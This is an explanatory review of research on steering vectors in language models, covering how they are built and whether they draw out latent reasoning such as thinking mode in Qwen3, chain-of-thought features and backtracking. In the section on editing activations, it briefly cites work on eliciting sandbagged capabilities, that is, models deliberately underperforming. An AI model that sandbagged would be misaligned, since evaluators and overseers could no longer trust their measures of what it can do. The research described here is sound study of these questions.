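# Steering vectors that improve reasoning by eliciting latent capability

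## What is a steering vector, and why expect it to change style rather than skill?

A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a language model's internal state while it runs. It changes the intermediate results of the computation, and therefore the text the model produces, but not the model's weights, which are the billions of numbers learned in training. Researchers have used steering vectors to make models more formal, more flattering or less likely to refuse a request. Most of these vectors change how a model sounds and either leave its skill unchanged or reduce it. In a smaller group of experiments, accuracy on mathematics, science or coding problems rises, or a hidden ability reappears. Those results raise the question of whether the vector drew on an ability already in the weights or added a new one.

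### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it and repeats. Nearly all current models are transformers, which compute these probabilities through a stack of layers. The seven- and eight-billion-parameter models common in steering studies have 28 or 32 layers.

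Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the structure in terms that later work has kept. The model first turns each token into a vector, several thousand numbers long in models of this size. Every layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. The running sum is the residual stream, and there is one for each token position. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, writes a single step as

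h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + block_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1))

where h_ℓ is the residual stream after layer ℓ. Within each layer, attention heads copy information across from earlier token positions, and a second component processes each position separately. After the last layer, an output step converts the vector into scores for the next token.

Layers pass information to each other only through this sum, and anything added to it stays unless a later layer removes it. A vector added after layer 15 therefore reaches every later layer. The numbers in the stream at any point are the model's activations, and a direction in the space of activations can correspond to a property of the text, such as whether the model is about to refuse.

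### Two ways to obtain a vector

The commoner method takes a difference in means. A researcher runs the model on texts that show some property and on texts that do not, records the activations at one layer, averages each group and subtracts:

v = (mean activation with the property) − (mean activation without it)

Suppose the stream held only two numbers. Two formal texts give (5, 1) and (7, 3), with mean (6, 2). Two casual texts give (1, 2) and (3, 2), with mean (2, 2). The difference between the means is (4, 0), and dividing by its length gives the unit vector (1, 0). The formal texts differ from each other in the second number, but both groups average 2 there, so subtracting the means leaves 0.

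The simplest version needs a single pair of contrasting prompts. Contrastive activation addition extends it to many pairs, as *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) explains. One group can also consist of selected passages instead of whole prompts. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) labelled the passages where a model backtracked in its reasoning, averaged the activations there and subtracted the average over the full dataset.

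The other method is to train the vector by optimisation while the model's weights stay frozen. *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (2022) gives an early recipe, which starts by injecting a random vector into GPT-2. Gradient descent then repeatedly adjusts the vector to raise the probability that the model assigns to a chosen target sentence. A reward can replace the target sentence. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025), Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues placed a trainable vector after every layer and rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems.

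Vectors from the two methods can point in quite different directions and still work in much the same way. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) compared difference-in-means and trained vectors for refusal. The cosine similarity between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, ranged from 0.10 to 0.42. Yet the sets of internal connections that carried the effect overlapped by roughly 90% or more.

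Either way, the vector is small. In Qwen2.5-7B, a vector at one layer has 3,584 numbers. In *Activation Flow*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) compare this with an adapter (a compact add-on to the model's weights) they trained, which has 10.1 million.

### Three ways to edit an activation

Let h be an activation and v a steering vector of length 1. To compute the dot product h·v, multiply matching entries and add the results. This gives the coordinate of h along v, which is how far h extends in that direction. For h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), the coordinate is 3×1 + 4×0 = 3. Researchers edit h in three ways, shown here for h = (3, 4) and for h = (−1, 2), whose coordinate is −1.

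| Edit | Formula | (3, 4) becomes | (−1, 2) becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, with a = 3 | h + a·v | (6, 4) | (2, 2) |
| Removal | h − (h·v)v | (0, 4) | (0, 2) |
| Setting to a target, with t = 6 | h − (h·v)v + t·v | (6, 4) | (6, 2) |

Addition and setting give the same result on the first activation but different results on the second, because addition shifts every activation by the same amount, while setting moves every activation to the same coordinate along v. Removal is setting with t = 0. All three operations leave each activation's second number, its coordinate perpendicular to v, unchanged.

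The third edit is a reference graft when its target t comes from a run in which the model behaves as the researcher wants. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) set t to the average coordinate over such runs and note that the edit works while "injecting no per-question information". That depends on the averaging, since t can differ from case to case when it comes from a single paired vector, as it does in *Context or Knowledge* (2026), a study of how models attribute their own answers.

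Adding a steering vector also requires choosing a strength, *a*. If *a* is too small, the vector has no visible effect, and if it is too large, the text is ruined. Because activations differ in scale between layers and models, *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) reports the length of the added vector as a fraction of the typical length of a residual stream activation. For example, if a typical activation were (3, 4), which has length 5, adding a vector of length 3 would be a relative strength of 0.6.

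### The models, and how to score a gain

A base model is trained to predict the next token in a large body of text, but not to produce long reasoning. Many steering studies use instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to answer requests helpfully.

A reasoning model, which some papers call a thinking model, writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are early examples. DeepSeek built R1 with reinforcement learning and supervised training, then distilled it into smaller models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters by training them to imitate its reasoning. Venhoff and colleagues compared five of these distilled models with five other models on 100 tasks. The distilled models averaged 27.6 sentences per response, against 14.4 for the others, and spent more of those sentences backtracking and expressing doubt.

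Many such models get their habits from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem several times, an automatic checker compares each final answer with the known one without grading the intermediate steps, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In the version that Sinii and colleagues used, the reward depended on a correct answer inside a marked box.

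To compare a steered model with a stronger one, researchers often compute gap recovery, the share of the accuracy difference that the vector closes:

gap recovery = (steered − weaker) / (stronger − weaker)

If a base model solves 40% of a test, the reasoning model trained from it solves 80%, and the base model with a steering vector solves 70%, the vector has recovered 30 of the 40 points, or 75% of the gap. This percentage is unstable when the gap is small. If the two models were 4 points apart on a 200-question test, the gap would be eight questions, and two lucky answers would count as 25% recovery.

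Researchers also need to run a random-direction control, which repeats the experiment with a random vector of the same size. If the random vector works equally well, the chosen direction did not matter. Raj drew 20 random vectors for each of 109 steering settings. The real vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by 12.4 percentage points on average, while the random ones left it almost unchanged.

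Matching a random vector's size to the real one's is a fairly weak test. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a random vector lies nearly at right angles to any direction the model uses, so it may disturb the model less. Raj therefore added a stricter control, scaling random vectors until they disrupted predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the real vector did. In another control, Raj kept the original examples but randomly flipped which member of each pair counted as positive. Both controls had effects near zero. Le and colleagues apply the edit to the unimpaired model as well, to check that it does no harm there.

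### Why a gain in accuracy needs explaining

Suppose we add a fixed vector while a model multiplies 17 by 23 to get 391, and again while it multiplies 14 by 19 to get 266. Because the vector is the same in both runs, it cannot supply the steps or the answer specific to each problem. Those must come from the prompt and the model's own computation.

The same reasoning applies to softer skills. Suppose a "wise" vector is built from a hundred wise answers and a hundred thoughtless ones. Each wise answer is wise for reasons specific to its question. One spots a conflict of interest, while another advises waiting a week. These details point in different directions and tend to cancel in the average, as the second number did in the formal and casual texts above. The features that the wise answers share remain, and much of what they share is likely to be style, such as a measured tone or frequent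 qualifications. Steering with this vector should therefore make a model sound wiser without improving its judgement.

Experiments on style mostly fit this picture. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, built vectors for 36 writing preferences in two models. Formal tone, bullet points and capitals for emphasis were among the easiest to induce, while rhyme and screenplay format were among the hardest. A constant push suits a quality that every sentence can have, but a rhyme has to come at the end of a line and fit the line before.

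Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found a similar split across 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. Another model scored how well each response showed the target behaviour, from 0 to 100. For personality traits, steering scored 90.8, slightly above the 87.9 for a plain instruction. For public figures such as Marie Curie, it scored 51.4, against 89.1 for the instruction. They suggest that steering struggles to inject knowledge. But the instruction worked on the same model, so the weights already held enough information about these figures to play them, and a vector can fail to elicit an ability the model already has.

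How much skill a model loses depends on the steering strength and the test. At mild strengths, contrastive activation addition lowers scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, by only a couple of points, according to earlier results that *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reviews. Such exams can miss other damage. *Steering at the Source* (2026) describes persona vectors that made a model's prose incoherent while its MMLU score barely changed. Raj picked steering strengths that lowered scores on three multiple-choice benchmarks by at most three points, then tested those settings on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that the model must solve in writing. Accuracy fell by 10.2 points on average. With only 64 problems per setting, just 14 of the 56 individual results were clear declines, so the average is more reliable than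 any single result.

Heavier steering reduces accuracy more. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 styles, including humorous, empathetic and authoritative, with an automatic tool that edits several internal features at once. The styles came through more strongly than under a plain instruction, but MMLU accuracy was 46% with steering and 66% with the instruction in an 8-billion-parameter model, and 73% and 87% in a 70-billion-parameter one. Part of the loss came from garbled text, since responses with no readable answer counted as wrong. Instructing the model to adopt the same styles did not reduce accuracy, so the loss came from the edits rather than the styles.

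Given that record, the natural explanation for a vector that raises accuracy is that it selects a procedure the model can already run. Later layers process h + a·v, and h still contains the problem. If the model can work step by step, or check a result before committing to it, one constant signal could switch that procedure on for every problem, and the procedure would produce an answer specific to each one. The "wise" vector might improve judgement if wise answers share a habit, such as weighing the opposite case, that the model can apply to a new question.

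Billa's results offer some support for this. Billa applied a model's output step to its intermediate layers and measured how often the correct answer already ranked first. Across 24 families of simple concepts, this score closely predicted how well steering worked, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. Steering had a strong effect on prompts about continents, which scored high, and almost none on prompts about odd and even numbers, which scored close to zero. These results show that steering depends on what a model already represents, but the tests covered only single next tokens, so it remains open whether this extends to a long piece of reasoning.

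Sinii and colleagues go further and adopt the working assumption that a vector can only amplify features the network already contains. If so, every gain from a vector reveals latent capability, which is ability that the weights support but the model does not ordinarily show. The assumption is fairly plausible for a difference-in-means vector, which is computed from the model's own activations. It is less so for trained vectors. One vector per layer in Llama 3.1 8B comes to 131,072 numbers, fitted to a reward over thousands of problems. Those numbers could encode general lessons about the task, even though they contain nothing specific to the next problem. Distinguishing this kind of teaching from elicitation requires separate tests.

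A steering vector can also raise a model's score by changing only how it formats its answers. If the checker looks for the answer inside a box, a vector that gets the model to use the box will raise accuracy without changing its mathematics. A random vector of equal size is unlikely to have that effect, so such a gain passes the random-direction control.

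## Can a vector switch on step-by-step reasoning that a model already has?

The clearest way to test whether a vector can draw on an existing ability is to use a model that certainly has it. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 models are suitable because they can reason step by step before answering, in thinking mode, or start answering immediately, in direct mode. Both modes use the same weights, and only a few tokens in the prompt differ.

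The developers deliberately built in both modes. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), they first trained their largest models to reason at length, then trained them further on a mixture of examples with and without reasoning. The small models, including the 8-billion-parameter one, learned both modes by imitating larger models. To select direct mode, the software starts the response with an empty thinking block, which is a marker that opens the reasoning followed immediately by one that closes it. The model then continues as if it had already finished reasoning.

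Models still do some reasoning in direct mode. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) tested Qwen3-8B on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American contest for strong secondary school students. In direct mode, the model solved 24% of the problems and wrote 4,062 tokens per response. In thinking mode, it solved 63% and wrote 11,394 tokens. Four thousand tokens is enough for a full worked solution, but direct mode mostly leaves out the long exploration and checking.

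### Steering from direct mode towards thinking mode

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, tried to produce the missing reasoning with a vector. They ran Qwen3-8B in thinking and direct modes and recorded its activations at layer 18 of 36. To get their think direction v, a difference-in-means vector, they subtracted the average activation over direct-mode responses from the average over thinking-mode responses.

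They then kept the model in direct mode and added a·v to the output of layer 18 at every token it generated. At strength a = 1, adding the vector to the direct-mode mean gives exactly the thinking-mode mean. They tested this on 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024.

| Strength a | Accuracy | Mean length (tokens) | Responses that finished | Reflection words per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.189 | 2,800 | 100% | 1.9 |
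| 0.25 | 0.200 | 3,600 | 100% | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.289 | 6,200 | 100% | 12.4 |
| 0.75 | 0.467 | 9,200 | 99% | 32.6 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 15,800 | 76% | 81.2 |

Reflection words are expressions such as "wait", "alternatively" and "let me check". In its own thinking mode, the model scored 0.74 on the same problems. At full strength, therefore,

gap recovery = (0.600 − 0.189) / (0.74 − 0.189) = 0.411 / 0.551 ≈ 75%

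This figure is rough because Zhu and colleagues sampled only one response per problem. An accuracy of 0.600 means 54 correct answers out of 90, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the gap recovery could be anywhere from about 55% to 95%. But the rise from 17 correct answers to 54 is far too large to be luck.

At full strength, 24% of responses also hit the 32,768-token limit. Any without a boxed answer by then counted as wrong. Some of these might have reached the right answer with more tokens, but others may have kept reasoning endlessly.

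The steering experiment had no random-direction control, but a generic disturbance is unlikely to explain the results because accuracy, response length and the use of reflection words all rose steadily with steering strength.

For getting better answers, the vector is worse than Qwen3's built-in thinking mode, which scores 0.74 and needs no access to the activations. Zhu and colleagues also did not test the simplest alternative, asking the model in direct mode to think step by step, so we can't say whether the vector improves direct mode more than that prompt would. *Thinking Inertia* (2026), a study of how well models obey instructions not to reason, does include that condition.

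### The same reflection words with fewer correct answers

Zhu and colleagues were mainly interested in reinforcement learning. Researchers often train a model like Qwen3 in direct mode by rewarding correct answers, then report that its accuracy in that mode improves. When Zhu and colleagues did this with Qwen3-8B, accuracy on the 90 problems rose from 0.17 to 0.43. Responses also grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens, and reflection words rose from 1.3 to 13.0 per response.

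At strength 0.5, the steered model wrote 12.4 reflection words per response, about as many as the trained model, and its responses were nearly as long. But it scored 0.29, while the trained model scored 0.43. That is a difference of about 13 problems out of 90, more than sampling error would normally produce. The steered model matched the trained model's accuracy only at a strength of about 0.75, where it wrote two and a half times as many reflection words.

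A vector can make a model sound as if it is reasoning carefully without giving it the same benefit as careful reasoning. Counting words like "wait" is therefore a poor way to measure whether steering has improved reasoning.

The way Zhu and colleagues built the vector may explain part of the shortfall. Thinking-mode responses contain about 120 reflection words each, compared with about two in direct-mode responses, so the difference between the averages probably encodes some of that wording as well as whatever improves the reasoning. A fixed vector is also applied at the same strength to every token, whereas training can teach a model to check its work at particular moments.

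Training also moved the model's activations outside the think direction. Zhu and colleagues measured the shift at layer 18, this time feeding the model identical text in each condition so that wording could not affect the result. Training moved the activations 56% of the distance between the two modes along the think direction, and about equally far at right angles to it. No multiple of the think vector can reproduce the shift at right angles.

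### Does training in direct mode teach anything new?

Zhu and colleagues argue that most of the gain from training in direct mode comes from "thinking leakage", in which training partly reactivates the thinking mode instead of teaching the model better ways to solve problems. Better answer formatting is unlikely to explain the gain, because the training reward depended on a line beginning "Answer:", while the test score depended on a boxed expression.

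They first tested scaling up the weight change, which required no further training. If training turns the original weights W into W + ΔW, and ΔW points towards thinking mode, then W + cΔW with c above 1 should go further in that direction. With c = 3, accuracy in direct mode rose from 0.43 to 0.72, but it did not exceed thinking mode's 0.74 at any value of c. With c = 5, it fell back to 0.42 and most responses reached the token limit.

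After 15 training steps the model scored 0.194, hardly better than before. More surprisingly, multiplying the small weight change from those steps by seven raised accuracy to 0.68. The steps probably found a direction in the weights that brings out an ability the model already had, since they are unlikely to have taught it to solve half of the problems while barely improving its score. Zhu and colleagues chose the scaling factors on the same 90 problems, so the peak scores are slightly inflated. The ceiling at 0.74 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because large changes to the weights eventually damage any model.

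The scaled models also started writing the marker that closes a thinking block. In direct mode, the prompt has already closed the block, the reward does not depend on the marker, and the original model never wrote it in 1,260 responses. With c = 3, it appeared in 51% of responses. Across all the scaled models, every response that contained the marker had it exactly once, typically 91% of the way through, compared with 92% in thinking mode. We would not expect this if training had taught a separate, better direct mode, so it is probably the most convincing evidence of leakage in the study.

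In a second test, Zhu and colleagues edited the activations. Using only the original model, they found eight directions at each layer that separate the two modes. One was the mean difference between the modes, and the other seven captured most of the remaining variation. While the trained model generated its answers, they replaced its coordinates along these directions with those of the original model reading the same tokens. They applied this eight-direction reference graft at every layer except the last.

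The graft reduced the trained model's accuracy from 0.411 to 0.244. The original model scored 0.189 in this experiment, so the graft removed 75% of the gain from training. Replacing eight random directions removed none of the gain, and replacing the eight directions in which activations vary most removed 22%. Replacing only the mean difference also removed 22%, which fits the idea that a single vector captures only part of the difference between the modes.

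The reverse graft, from the trained model into the original, raised accuracy from 0.189 to 0.300, half of the gain. This result is less secure, because grafting the directions of greatest variation transferred a quarter of the gain, and the two grafts differ by ten correct responses out of 180. Unlike a fixed vector, the grafted values can also carry information about the problem, because they come from a second model processing the same problem and change from token to token.

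The third line of evidence concerns how the empty thinking block puts the model in non-thinking mode. The block can affect the response only through attention heads, and in Qwen3-8B just seven of the 1,152 heads give it at least 10% of their attention. When Zhu and colleagues stopped the 5% of heads that attend to the block most from reading it, the activations moved 78% of the way to thinking mode along the think direction. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads moved them 3%.

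Training acts through some of the same heads. Copying the output of a single head from the trained model into the original reproduced 44% of the shift along the think direction. That head gives a quarter of its attention to the empty block and sits in layer 18, where the steering experiment added its vector. The head experiments measured activations on recorded text, not accuracy, so they help locate the switch between modes but don't show how many more problems the model solves when it is switched this way.

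Rewarding correct answers pushes the model towards thinking mode because correct responses tend to fit that mode slightly better than wrong ones. Zhu and colleagues scored 5,120 responses by how much more probable each was under the original model in thinking mode than in direct mode. Among responses to the same question, the correct ones ranked about three percentile points higher on this score than the wrong ones. Training reinforces correct responses, so it applies this small bias repeatedly. A single training step moved the activations slightly towards thinking mode, and shuffling the rewards among responses to the same question removed the effect.

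Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) found the same leakage with a different kind of training. In *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, they trained Qwen3-8B in direct mode to match the next-token probabilities of a copy of itself in thinking mode. The copy did not need to see a correct solution, although earlier work had credited the gains to showing it one. Average direct-mode accuracy on three sets of contest problems rose from 19.3% to 44.6% when the copy saw only the problem, and to 33.1% when it also saw the solution. When the copy saw the solution but was in direct mode, accuracy barely changed, at 19.5%.

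*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) reports the same pattern for the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, with gains of 16 to 23 points when the copy doesn't see the solution and 6 to 11 points when it does. These experiments strongly support elicitation, because a copy that sees only the problem can pass on only what the model's own thinking mode can do.

However, the amount of leakage through reinforcement learning may vary. Adhinarta and colleagues gained only 4.4 points on their problems when they used reinforcement learning in direct mode. Zhu and colleagues ran their accuracy experiments only on the 8-billion-parameter model. The two smaller models they trained shifted less towards thinking mode, covering 40% and 21% of the distance between modes.

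### One edit at the first token

Asking a model to reason step by step, known as chain-of-thought prompting, often gets it to do so, though most models have no built-in switch for this. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) looked for a change to the model's activations that could replace the prompt. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. Each feature has its own direction in activation space, so turning a feature up amounts to adding a steering vector.

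They gave each model 1,000 school mathematics questions from the GSM8K training set, once asking it to work step by step and once telling it to answer without explanation. They compared the features active at the first generated token, shortlisted those that differed most, and tried turning up each one. They kept one feature for each of the two Llama models, five for Qwen3 and ten for Gemma 3. During testing, they applied the edit only at the first generated token. The table gives accuracy on the GSM8K test set, with gap recovery measured against the step-by-step prompt.

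| Model | Direct prompt | Direct prompt with edit | Step-by-step prompt | Gap recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5% | 73.3% | 79.3% | 89% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.7% | 88.8% | 96.1% | 85% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7.9% | 60.6% | 59.7% | 102% |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.5% | 60.0% | 61.1% | 96% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.4% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 94% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.2% | 70.9% | 92.7% | 71% |

The choice of feature matters. In Llama 3.1 8B, ten runs with randomly chosen features averaged 26.1%, barely above the unedited score.

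The gains are less impressive because the direct prompt told the models not to explain, which pushed the baseline scores in the first column below what the models ordinarily achieve. The edit mostly cancels the effect of that instruction. In five of the six models, the step-by-step prompt still scored higher than the edit.

The comparison for Qwen3-4B also overstates how well the edit does relative to step-by-step prompting. The model's step-by-step responses seem to have hit a limit of about 512 tokens, since they averaged 510 tokens with very little variation on one of the other tests. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives 87.8% on GSM8K for the base model of the same size, well above the 61.1% that He and colleagues measured with the step-by-step prompt.

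The edit's main advantage is shorter answers. The edited Llama 3.1 8B wrote 83 tokens per answer, against 234 with the step-by-step prompt, and the 70-billion-parameter model wrote 53 against 268. That is a large reduction in length for a loss of six or seven points, although a prompt asking for brief working might achieve much the same.

An edit at one token may affect the whole answer by changing how the answer begins. The edit changed Llama 3.1 8B's most likely first token from a dollar sign or a number, as in a bare answer, to "Let", a common way to begin a worked solution. Once the response has begun with "Let", ordinary next-token prediction may be enough to produce most of the solution. He and colleagues found that the effect of the single feature dropped sharply when they applied it even one step later, which supports this explanation. It would be useful to test how well the model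 does when someone starts its answer with "Let" without editing its activations.

He and colleagues also have evidence that the features matter beyond the first word. They suppressed 25 of them in Qwen3-4B throughout its step-by-step answers, and accuracy on GSM8K fell from 61.1% to 12.1% while the answers stayed just as long. But they don't report suppressing random features to the same degree for comparison, so the edit may have damaged the model more generally.

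The trigger does not seem to determine how good the reasoning is. In Llama 3.1 8B, the feature was more active under the step-by-step prompt than under the direct one, but no more active before right answers than before wrong ones. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), which studied features in a distilled reasoning model, concludes that reasoning depends on many features working together and not on a separate module. A single feature could still trigger the reasoning that those features carry out together.

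He and colleagues also tried an ordinary difference-in-means vector, computed at the last token of the prompt. In Llama 3.1 8B it reached 68.4%, close to the feature's result. It had no effect in Qwen3-4B, and they suggest that such vectors mix reasoning with formatting and other differences between the prompts. Yet Zhu and colleagues got a large gain from a difference-in-means vector in a model of the same family. They averaged over whole responses and added the vector at every generated token, so the tokens used to compute a vector and the number of tokens it is added to may matter more than whether it is sparse.

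### Where reasoning does not help

On GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, the edit changed accuracy by between −9 and +3 points across the six models. The step-by-step prompt did worse, lowering accuracy in all six. He et al. conclude that these questions depend little on multi-step reasoning.

The token limit is a more likely explanation. Guessing among four options gives 25%, and the step-by-step prompt scored below that in five of the six models, which suggests that many responses stopped before reaching an answer. He and colleagues also tested a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, whose GPQA responses averaged more than 3,500 tokens. It scored 34.3% with the direct prompt, 41.4% with the edit and 42.9% with the step-by-step prompt. Reasoning does seem to help on the science questions when a model is trained for it and has enough tokens to finish.

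More reasoning lowers scores on some tasks. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tests operations on individual characters, such as finding the longest string in a list. Given one worked example, Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.899 in direct mode and 0.819 in thinking mode, so a vector that switched on thinking mode perfectly would lower its score.

### Adding a vector to models that already reason step by step

In *Nudging Hidden States*, Ieong, Chen and colleagues (2026) set a harder standard by comparing steering with a step-by-step prompt instead of a direct prompt. They tested four models that answer spoken questions, using mathematics at three school levels and a set of science problems. Each vector was the difference between a model's activations with and without a short step-by-step cue, and they added it at several of the last layers throughout the response.

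One version computed a new vector for each test question. Another used a vector averaged over 100 spoken mathematics problems, and the third used one averaged over the same problems in text. Their average gains over the step-by-step prompt were 1.9, 1.4 and 2.5 points respectively. Of the 12 combinations of model and method, 11 improved and the other lost 0.1 points.

In Phi-4-Multimodal and Qwen2.5-Omni, most of the gain came from the step-by-step prompt, which raised accuracy by 27 and 29 points. The best vector added another 2.5 and 1.0 points. In Voxtral and Audio Flamingo 3, the prompt raised accuracy by only 3.2 and 0.5 points, and the best vector added 4.3 and 4.4. Ieong and colleagues point out that audio training can weaken a model's ability to follow instructions. A vector may be most useful when a model can reason step by step but does not reliably do so when asked.

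Some scores fell even though the averages rose. The text-derived vector raised Audio Flamingo 3 from 30.4% to 42.9% on elementary mathematics but lowered it from 27.4% to 20.0% on college mathematics. The experiments also lacked a random-direction control, which matters more for gains of two points than for gains of forty. Still, a vector computed only from text helped with spoken questions, and about ten text problems were enough to compute a good one. This suggests that the models represent the decision to reason step by step in much the same way for text and speech.

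### Base models with no ready-made mode

All of these models had learned to reason step by step, at least on request, before steering. Base models have had no such training, and steering improves them less. *Eliciting Chain-of-Thought in Base LLMs via Gradient-Based Representation Optimization* (Wang, Ma and Xu, 2026) steered four base models with vectors built from responses with and without reasoning. On GSM8K, a difference-in-means vector raised Mistral 7B's accuracy from 11.3% to 13.4% and Gemma 7B's from 21.6% to 23.6%.

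Their own method did better, reaching 17.2% and 28.8%. It adjusts the activations separately at each token, rather than adding a fixed vector, until a classifier classifies them as step-by-step reasoning, with a penalty for moving too far from their original values. Wang and colleagues say the method can only elicit reasoning ability that a model acquired in pretraining.

The small gains from fixed vectors do not prove that base models have little latent reasoning ability. Wang and colleagues used the same strength for every fixed vector in their main comparison, but strength can matter greatly. Qwen3-8B gained almost nothing at a strength of 0.25 and 41 points at 1. They also used GPT-4 to classify the example responses, all of which came from one base model, Mistral 7B, that rarely reasons well. A reasoning model would supply better examples, and some researchers have used one to steer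 the base model it was trained from.

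## Can a vector make a model backtrack or check its work, and does that help?

Besides switching on step-by-step reasoning as a whole, researchers have tried to steer single behaviors within it, such as checking a result or abandoning an approach that isn't working. Reasoning models show these behaviors far more often than other models, so a vector that produced them might also give another model some of the reasoning models' extra accuracy.

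Three habits matter most here. A model backtracks when it drops its current approach and tries another, verifies when it tests a claim (for example, on a case where it knows the answer), and states uncertainty when it writes that it may be wrong. All three appear in this invented trace of a model working out the price of 12 pens sold in packs of three at £2 a pack.

| Sentence | Behaviour |
|---|---|
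| 12 pens at £2 is £24. | Deduction (wrong) |
| That seems a lot for some pens. | Uncertainty |
| By that method 3 pens would cost £6, but a pack of 3 costs £2. | Verification |
| Wait, I should count packs instead. | Backtracking |
| 12 pens make 4 packs, so they cost £8. | Deduction |

The check works because it reveals a contradiction. If the model had written the same reflection word, "Wait", but then repeated its multiplication, it would still have got the answer wrong.

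### A vector for each habit

Venhoff and colleagues extracted vectors for four behaviours, including backtracking, from three distilled DeepSeek-R1 models. The models answered 500 tasks in ten categories, from mathematical logic to creative problem solving. GPT-4o split each response into passages and gave each passage one of six labels: restating the task, deduction, recalling knowledge, testing an example, expressing uncertainty or backtracking. Testing an example is the closest of these to checking work. For example, in a response to a riddle about something with cities but no houses, GPT-4o gave this label to a sentence that considered a city without residential buildings.

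They left out deduction and restating the task, which other models do about as often. For each of the other four behaviours, they computed a difference-in-means vector from up to ten tokens per labelled passage. The first of these was the token just before the passage, where the model turns to the behaviour. They then scaled the vector to the length of a typical activation. To choose a layer, they estimated how much adding the vector there would change the model's next-token probabilities. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they chose layer 12 of 32 for all four behaviours.

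Venhoff and colleagues tested the vectors on 50 new tasks. Adding a vector generally increased the share of the response that GPT-4o assigned to the vector's target behaviour, and subtracting it reduced that share. They did not score the answers, so the test shows how often a behaviour occurs but not whether the answers improve. Some of the tasks were open-ended, and responses stopped at 1,000 tokens.

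GPT-4o labelled both the examples used to build the vectors and the steered responses. If it tends to label any sentence containing "Wait" as backtracking, a vector that only inserted that word would appear to cause backtracking.

### A backtracking direction in the base model

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether reasoning training creates the backtracking direction or uses one that already exists. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, they compared DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B with Llama 3.1 8B, the base model that DeepSeek trained it from.

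The reasoning model wrote responses to 300 prompts, and GPT-4o marked the sentences where it backtracked. Ward and colleagues ran both models on these responses and recorded their activations at layer 10. They computed one difference-in-means vector from each model's activations near the backtracking. This gave them a vector from the base model even though that model does not backtrack in its own responses.

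They took the activations from 8 to 13 tokens before each backtracking sentence, a window that usually covers the start of the previous sentence. In the pen example, it would fall within the sentence about the pack of three. Attention heads copy information only from earlier tokens, so these activations can contain only information from before the word "Wait". Vectors from this window also produced more backtracking than vectors from the backtracking sentence.

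The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Both made the reasoning model backtrack to a similar degree, but neither made the base model backtrack.

A vector could produce this result just by raising the probability of "Wait". The model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its final activation with that token's output vector, so Ward and colleagues took the dot product of their steering vector with the output vectors for "wait" and "but". The base model's layer-10 vector had no substantial positive score for these words. Vectors from later layers did, but they were worse at causing backtracking. So the layer-10 vector does not directly raise the probability of "Wait", although later layers could still turn it into a "Wait" without any real reconsideration.

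Several other edits had much weaker effects, including adding the average activation, scaling activations up, and adding vectors for deduction or restating the task. But random noise noticeably increased the use of "Wait", and the text seemed to stay coherent. Perhaps later layers process a disturbed activation as they would one from reasoning that has gone wrong.

Ward and colleagues measured backtracking by counting "wait" and "hmm". They read a sample of the sentences flagged this way and judged about 83% to be backtracking. GPT-4o's labels matched the keyword labels in 63% of cases without steering, but in only 48% at the strongest setting they checked. Strong steering probably increases the use of these words somewhat more than it increases backtracking. They did not measure the model's accuracy.

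The main implication is that the direction exists before reasoning training, but the mechanism that turns it into backtracking is either missing or not connected to it. Representing something like "this argument is going badly" would help a base model predict text by people who change their minds. Reasoning training may then only need to connect that signal to backtracking. If so, finding a direction in a base model does not show that the model has the matching skill, since a vector's effect depends on what later layers do with it.

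The direction is also active on many tokens with no backtracking nearby, and the model sometimes backtracks when the direction is inactive. Ward and colleagues suspect that the direction is one of several signals that work together. They studied only one pair of models.

Results from another model family suggest that the mechanism for reflection can be partly present before reasoning training. In *From Emergence to Control*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. The model reflected on its own work in 0.6% of responses. When given the opening of a distilled reasoning model's solution, cut off just before the word "wait", it reflected in 18.6% of cases. The distilled model reflects in almost all of its responses.

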